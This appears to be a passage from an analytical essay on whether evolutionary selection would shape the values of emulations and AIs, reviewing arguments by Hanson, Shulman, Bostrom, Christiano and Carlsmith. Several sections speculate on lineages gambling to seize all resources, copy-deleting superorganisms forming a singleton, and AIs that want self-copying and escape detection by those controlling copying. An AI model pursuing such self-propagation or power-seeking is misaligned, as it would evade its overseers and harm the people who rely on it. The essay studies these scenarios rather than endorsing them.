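Dai's cautious lineage would reach 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ members, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shulman objected to Sinn's proof because of such limits, arguing that it concerns infinitely many trials, while a lineage in our universe can grow only to a finite size. He thought creatures that value their final share of resources linearly would tend to win.

Sinn's main theorem covers gambles that kill nobody. Shulman described the proof as showing that a lineage which repeatedly risks extinction will eventually die out, but that is only Sinn's preliminary argument. The limit on time still weakens the main theorem. Suppose the universe has room for 10⁸⁰ creatures. At a growth factor of 100, Dai's cautious lineage would fill it in 40 generations. The gambling lineage can fill it that soon only if it wins at least 27 times out of 40, and the probability of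 that is about 2 percent. So the cautious lineage is still strongly favored in a finite universe, but the odds against the gambling lineage are about 50 to 1 instead of 10⁷⁵ to 1.

Hanson replied that a battle for the solar system would be one of many events in the next trillion years that could wipe out a lineage, so evolved creatures had no reason to treat it differently. Even if it were the last such danger, there could have been no earlier series of last dangers to eliminate creatures with the wrong attitude toward it. He thought a mind working out its very long-term preferences from its shorter-term ones would find the logarithm the obvious choice.

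Hanson was right that selection cannot prepare creatures for an event that happens only once. But this means selection has tested logarithmic preferences in the final contest no more than linear ones, and his view of how a mind would extend them to that contest is a guess about how minds generalize. Shulman answered that foresighted creatures that directly want total reproductive success would adopt whatever local behavior served it best, without waiting for mutation and selection. This does not settle the matter either because, as Hanson replied, wanting total success does not determine how a creature should weigh a small chance of everything against a guaranteed hundredth of it.

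War also breaks Sinn's assumption that lineages do not affect each other. Suppose 100 lineages hold a hundredth of the resources each, and 50 of them are linear. Each linear lineage in turn makes one attempt to seize everything, which has a 2 percent chance of success and destroys the lineage if it fails. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 64 percent, and if one does, the cautious lineages are gone. The linear type does better than its initial half share because its members' attempts are independent and only one has to succeed. Dai had warned that once lineages interact, nobody may be able to prove anything as general as Sinn's theorem.

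Hanson eventually retreated to the weaker claims that it was not obvious that evolution would produce creatures that care about final outcomes, or that such creatures would be neutral to risk. These are fair replies to anyone who thought terrible wars were certain. He also said that even risk-neutral creatures would have to be quite confident that a conflict was the last before they valued its spoils linearly. This repeats the mistake in his formula, because a linear creature accepts the same odds in the first war as in the last if later events will multiply its share by independent factors.

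### Mixed lineages and markets

Sinn assumed that everyone in a lineage chooses alike, but a lineage with mixed attitudes to shared risk grows faster, and Heller and Nehama show that the gain can be large. Suppose the safe option leaves each member 1 offspring, while a shared gamble leaves each member who takes it an average of either 4 or 0.25, with equal chances. A uniform lineage does not grow in the long run, whichever option it chooses. If half the members gamble, the lineage has a long-run growth factor of 1.25 per generation, and after 100 generations it is typically almost five billion times larger than a uniform one.

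They also simulated 10.7 million choices between randomly generated safe and risky options. A lineage whose members all had logarithmic preferences fell 2.1 percent short of the best possible growth per generation, and a risk-neutral lineage fell 7.7 percent short. A lineage whose members ranged evenly from risk-neutral to twice as risk-averse as the logarithmic creatures, on the usual economic scale, fell only 0.14 percent short.

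The mixed lineage does better by Sinn's standard because its expected logarithm of growth is higher. So the logarithm still measures how fast a lineage grows, but it no longer describes what the typical member wants. Heller and Nehama's result, however, requires a single genotype that produces different attitudes in roughly the right proportions. They think this is plausible because several simple distributions do almost equally well.

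In Sinn's model, lineages also cannot trade. Yudkowsky suggested that a lineage might give up a tenth of its resources now in exchange for a promise to recreate its members in a billion years, and doubted that logarithmic creatures would have an advantage in a world with such contracts. Hanson agreed that one could analyze worlds where growth is not simply multiplicative, but said nobody had done so yet. However, Lawrence Blume and David Easley had already studied markets in long-dated promises in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006).

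Blume and Easley consider an economy of limited size with complete markets, where people can buy a claim on goods in every possible future circumstance. They prove that only patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who keeps a share of consumption in the long run. If two traders discount the future equally and hold the same beliefs, trade fixes the ratio between the values they place on a little more consumption. If one trader's consumption shrank toward nothing, that trader's value would rise without limit, and the other's would have to rise with it. That cannot happen while the other has plenty, so both survive, whatever their attitudes to risk. In the 1992 paper that Hanson had recommended to the Extropians, by contrast, they had found that logarithmic investors beat others who save at the same rate. Attitudes to risk can matter again when markets are incomplete, meaning that people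 cannot trade some of the risks they face.

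## Would selection decide what emulations and AIs want?

The models so far assume that creatures pass on their preferences, and that these preferences affect how many descendants they leave. Either assumption could fail for emulations or AIs. Selection can change a population's values only if its members differ in what they value, copies tend to share their originals' values, and some values lead to more copies than others. There must also be enough rounds of copying for small differences in the number of copies to add up.

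The geneticist George Price captured the first three conditions in an equation. Suppose each member has some amount z of a trait, such as the fraction of its income that it spends on making copies, and leaves w copies. In each round, the population's average z changes by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies per member and Δz is the difference between a member's copies and the member itself. The first term is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies than others do. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives the example of a gene that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene becomes no more common, because every other gene in the species benefits equally.

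The second term covers changes that happen during copying. It could be large for software, since a company can retrain or edit every copy before putting it to work. Suppose one type of AI makes 1 percent more copies per cycle than the ordinary type, but its makers turn 2 percent of those copies back into ordinary ones. The type then shrinks by about 1 percent per cycle relative to the rest, despite its copying advantage.

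If nobody corrects the copies, a type that grows 1 percent faster per cycle than the rest goes from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 920 cycles. (The ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801.) That would take about 26,000 years with human generations of 28 years, and about two and a half years with one cycle a day. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, thought a population of emulations might double in days or less, since a copy needs no childhood. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites economic models in which emulations double the size of the economy every few weeks.

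Selection requires variation as well as fast copying. If a company runs a million identical copies of one AI, selection can't favor some of their values over others. Copying also passes on all of a mind's traits, including those that didn't help it compete. If the best programmer among a thousand candidates happens to love opera, and employers fill the market with copies of her, love of opera will spread even though it didn't make her a better programmer. The values of early emulations could depend largely on such accidents, which no theory of evolved preferences would predict.

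### "On Evolved Values"

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) made a broader prediction than he had in 2008. Humans can think abstractly, but their values are still a mess of habits and desires that they poorly understand. With enough further evolution, he expects descendants to "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants", because a creature in varied and changing surroundings can work out what to do more effectively if it knows what it is trying to achieve. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. *Evolved Desires* is mostly about whether creatures treat shared and separate risks differently, which he now counts among the "details".

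Hanson applies the prediction to both biological and artificial descendants, and to any environment that allows enough selection. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favor pleasing the mob. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favor gaining influence over that government. The prediction also holds if whole communities or work teams reproduce as units, because selection will then favor units that value their own reproduction and that of their parts.

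He also warns that a habit can spread for a while without being favored by selection in the long run. Someone may get more people to use the color purple, but if the other traits that led this person to promote purple reproduce less than their rivals, purple will eventually decline along with them. Hanson makes the same argument about altruism. If people build a useful bridge but leave fewer descendants as a result, fewer people in the future will be inclined to build bridges, and he asks whether this leaves civilization better off.

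The only escape Hanson sees is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilization, and would work only until the civilization met aliens who had kept evolving. He fears that such a civilization would slowly rot while clinging to its old values, and he does not think the escape is worth it. In a note added the same day, he allowed that there may be many equilibria, and that in some of them maximizing reproduction might also maximize other things people want, but he doubted that anyone could maintain such an equilibrium for long. A second note dates the basic idea to 14 years before *Evolved Desires*.

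### Desires and strategies

Dai's 2008 objection, that evolution selects strategies rather than utility functions, applies to this prediction. He thought people carry out behaviors that worked for their ancestors instead of calculating how to leave the most descendants, and that this might explain why they do not seem to care directly about the number. Hanson agrees about people today. He claims only that evolved creatures behave as if they valued descendants, and only in the environments that shaped them. He and Dai disagree about whether further selection would make leaving descendants a conscious aim.

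Natural selection gave humans a curiosity that responds to particular features of a problem, because ancestors with that curiosity left more descendants. *Thou Art Godshatter* grants that a creature could in principle work differently, doing everything for the sake of reproduction and investigating a puzzle only when it had reasoned that the knowledge would help it reproduce.

Bostrom points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks, and that most men have no great desire to. If technology and society stayed as they are, he would expect human preferences to catch up, but he sees several ways this could happen. People might come to want reproductive success for its own sake, as Hanson predicts. They might instead develop a strong instinctive aversion to birth control, or a culture that favored large families might spread before genes had time to change.

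Unlike evolution, AI designers can plan, so they could give a system an explicit desire for copies of itself, but they have little reason to. If customers decide which AIs run, the systems that spread will be those customers find useful. An AI that values pleasing customers for its own sake will be copied as often as one that pleases them in order to be copied, as long as pleasing them leads to copying. If it stops leading to copying, only the second AI will change its behavior, which is Hanson's case for explicit aims. But customers who can inspect an AI's motives may well prefer the first. Hanson's prediction therefore requires an environment that changes often and in which nobody who controls copying can detect and reject creatures that want copies above all.

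### Reproducing for the sake of something else

A creature can also have many descendants because they are useful for some further purpose. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, imagines one agent who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The first would work just as hard as the second to gather resources and would make people happy later, since starting sooner would let the second expand unchecked. If both plan well, selection should favor neither.

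Christiano explains why concern for the distant future has not come to dominate so far. Animals do not reason backward from distant goals, and human children inherit their parents' values poorly. Organizations have a similar problem, since a foundation meant to last must keep hiring staff whose values gradually pull it back toward those of the general population. Machines that could pass on their values exactly would remove this obstacle, and selection would then favor whoever cares most about the distant future, whatever they want to happen there. Christiano thus accepts Hanson's prediction about patience but rejects the idea that patient creatures must value descendants for their own sake. He expected altruists to gain influence, because selfish desires mostly concern the near term.

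Shulman worked out an example in a September 2012 blog post, listed in the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* as "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading". Two civilizations send self-copying probes to the stars. The Locusts want only to expand, while the Eudaimonians want to create happy lives but expand first. The Eudaimonian probes must carry instructions for creating those lives, which Shulman guesses might take up a billionth of the storage and slow the probes by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

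Such a small handicap would matter only if the race went on almost forever. But the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach, so the race ends, and the Eudaimonians can then turn to what they care about. Shulman also argued that probes could compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors, which would make mutation far rarer than in animals. One reader replied that the plan requires great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader worried that if attackers can seize settled star systems behind the frontier, the Eudaimonians can never safely stop arming themselves and use their resources for what they care about.

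The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI, took up the question in a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. Carlsmith (2025) uses Christiano's term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the view that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. He thinks it may well be false. He imagines "locusts" that want only to grow and consume. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to get to the next galaxy 1 percent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would refuse to do the same, and over 10 billion light-years would fall 100 million light-years behind.

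Shulman's trillionth and Carlsmith's 1 percent are illustrations, not measurements, and they describe different disadvantages. Shulman's is the disadvantage of carrying a goal along, which is probably tiny. Carlsmith's is the disadvantage of refusing to destroy what one hopes to use, which depends on physics that nobody yet knows well, such as how much extra speed burning a galaxy can provide. Shulman accepted that Eudaimonians would also burn some resources early on, when they gained more than they lost by doing so. Unlike the locusts, they would stop once few galaxies were left to claim.

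Carlsmith lists other ways good values could be a handicap. Those who hold them may refuse to lie or to use methods that cause suffering, and they may have fragile humans to protect. They may also spend resources on keeping their descendants' values from drifting, while rivals who don't care what their descendants want can use those resources elsewhere. He separates these cases from arms races, in which all sides would prefer to spend less and could gain from an agreement. Locusts have no reason to join such an agreement, because they like what the others want to prevent.

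It is also uncertain how bad a locust victory would be. Carlsmith notes that locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and fight rivals, and that consciousness might come with such intelligence. A commenter replying to Carlsmith estimated that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value, but wanted serious precautions unless defenders have a strong advantage in space combat.

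*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that advanced societies may have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies, because extra resources bring them less and less benefit. Even if this is true of most societies, selection would still favor any that kept expanding, and a single such lineage would end up with most of the galaxies. The paper also argues that evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things do, and copies of one mind might take cooperation much further than people can.

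### Superorganisms

In a 2010 paper, Shulman argues that selection among emulations would favor *superorganisms*, groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Much of their advantage comes from deleting copies freely, whereas emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape. To avoid the fatigue, boredom and distraction that slow human workers, a superorganism could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete that copy afterward. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the others.

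This productivity would let superorganisms displace other emulations, as Bob's copies displaced Alice's in Shulman's 2008 example. Shulman adds that a superorganism could profit from its improvements by limiting how many copies it makes, since too many would drive down its own wages. So the members of the most successful lineage might not want to reproduce as much as they can.

Shulman cites one survey on whether people would accept such a life. In 2009, philosophers were asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. As Shulman points out, the question concerned a person's own successor rather than sibling copies. The survey is therefore only weak evidence about whether anyone would agree to be deleted so that a sibling could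 take over the hardware.

Hanson also imagines a war in which striking first destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. Individuals who valued their own lives would find this terrible, but a superorganism would be left with a tenth of its members and the resources of both sides. If it could double every two weeks, it would be twice its original size in about nine weeks. Logarithmic preferences would not discourage this war, because victory is certain and the lineage ends up larger.

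In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that creatures with the same values coordinate better, but doubts the advantage is large. Among both species and human organizations, the winners share values closely on small scales, as in a single brain or a team, and much less on large ones. Copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and merging what they learn into one mind may be hard. A superorganism that keeps returning to a single saved copy would therefore innovate less, and a copy chosen for its average performance may be worse at every task than a specialist. Hanson also suspects that evolution has already made humans about as loyal to their teams as it easily can, and that more loyalty would reduce something else, such as mental agility.

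Hanson thinks contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end its life when it can no longer pay for hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from copies of other people, and extending those rights to dealings among copies of the same person would require little more. He concludes that emulations would, at most, form somewhat larger organizations than humans do.

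Hanson's argument about specialization gives good reason to doubt that one superorganism would absorb the economy, but weaker support for the claim that emulations would keep ordinary human attitudes to death. He concedes that selection would somewhat favor those who accept the end of their contracts peacefully, though probably much less than a superorganism would require. Both his account and the superorganism account fit his 2008 prediction that evolved creatures will be calm about losses that leave their lineage as well off as before.

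### Could anyone stop selection?

Bostrom considers two ways to keep evolution from eliminating the creatures he calls *eudaemonic*, which are conscious and enjoy things like humor, love and art for their own sake. One is to prevent fitter rivals from arising. Error correction could almost eliminate random mutation, but minds also change as they learn, add new abilities or exchange parts. And some people today would already be glad to give up leisure and make many copies of themselves. Preventing every such change might require a static society, which Bostrom finds as unattractive as Hanson does.

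The other way is to let evolution continue but change which creatures reproduce most, for instance by subsidizing eudaemonic minds and taxing their rivals. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could do this, because a country that paid such subsidies would lose ground to countries that did not, and selection would return as competition between countries. He thinks a singleton could leave most lives undisturbed and allow experiments, since it could step in later if an experiment went badly.

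This answers Hanson's fear of rot better than his talk of stopping evolution suggests, but his point about governments still applies. If a singleton decides who gets subsidies, selection will favor creatures that are good at obtaining them, whether or not they have the qualities the subsidies are meant to protect. Bostrom's scheme works only if officials can recognize those qualities reliably and creatures cannot capture the officials. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locusts are concerned, but he finds the necessary powers frightening. They could also bring totalitarian rule or permanent stagnation.

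Shulman argued in 2008 that copies of a few loyal people might form a singleton. His 2010 paper adds a way to keep its soldiers and police loyal, by replacing each copy with the saved original after a short period of work. If a mind had a 0.1 percent chance per day of changing its values, about 63 percent of copies would have changed after 1,000 days of continuous work, but a force restored from the saved originals each morning would not accumulate these changes. Rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, whose members would also return to saved states so that they could not reveal secrets to their own side.

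Competition could change the emulations before they managed any of this. If an alteration made minds more productive but risked insanity or changed values, Shulman expects that competitive pressure could force others to adopt it. The emulations that eventually formed a singleton might by then have values that humans would find quite alien. He therefore recommends selecting and testing the first emulations for benevolence, hoping that they will form the singleton before their values drift far from human ones.
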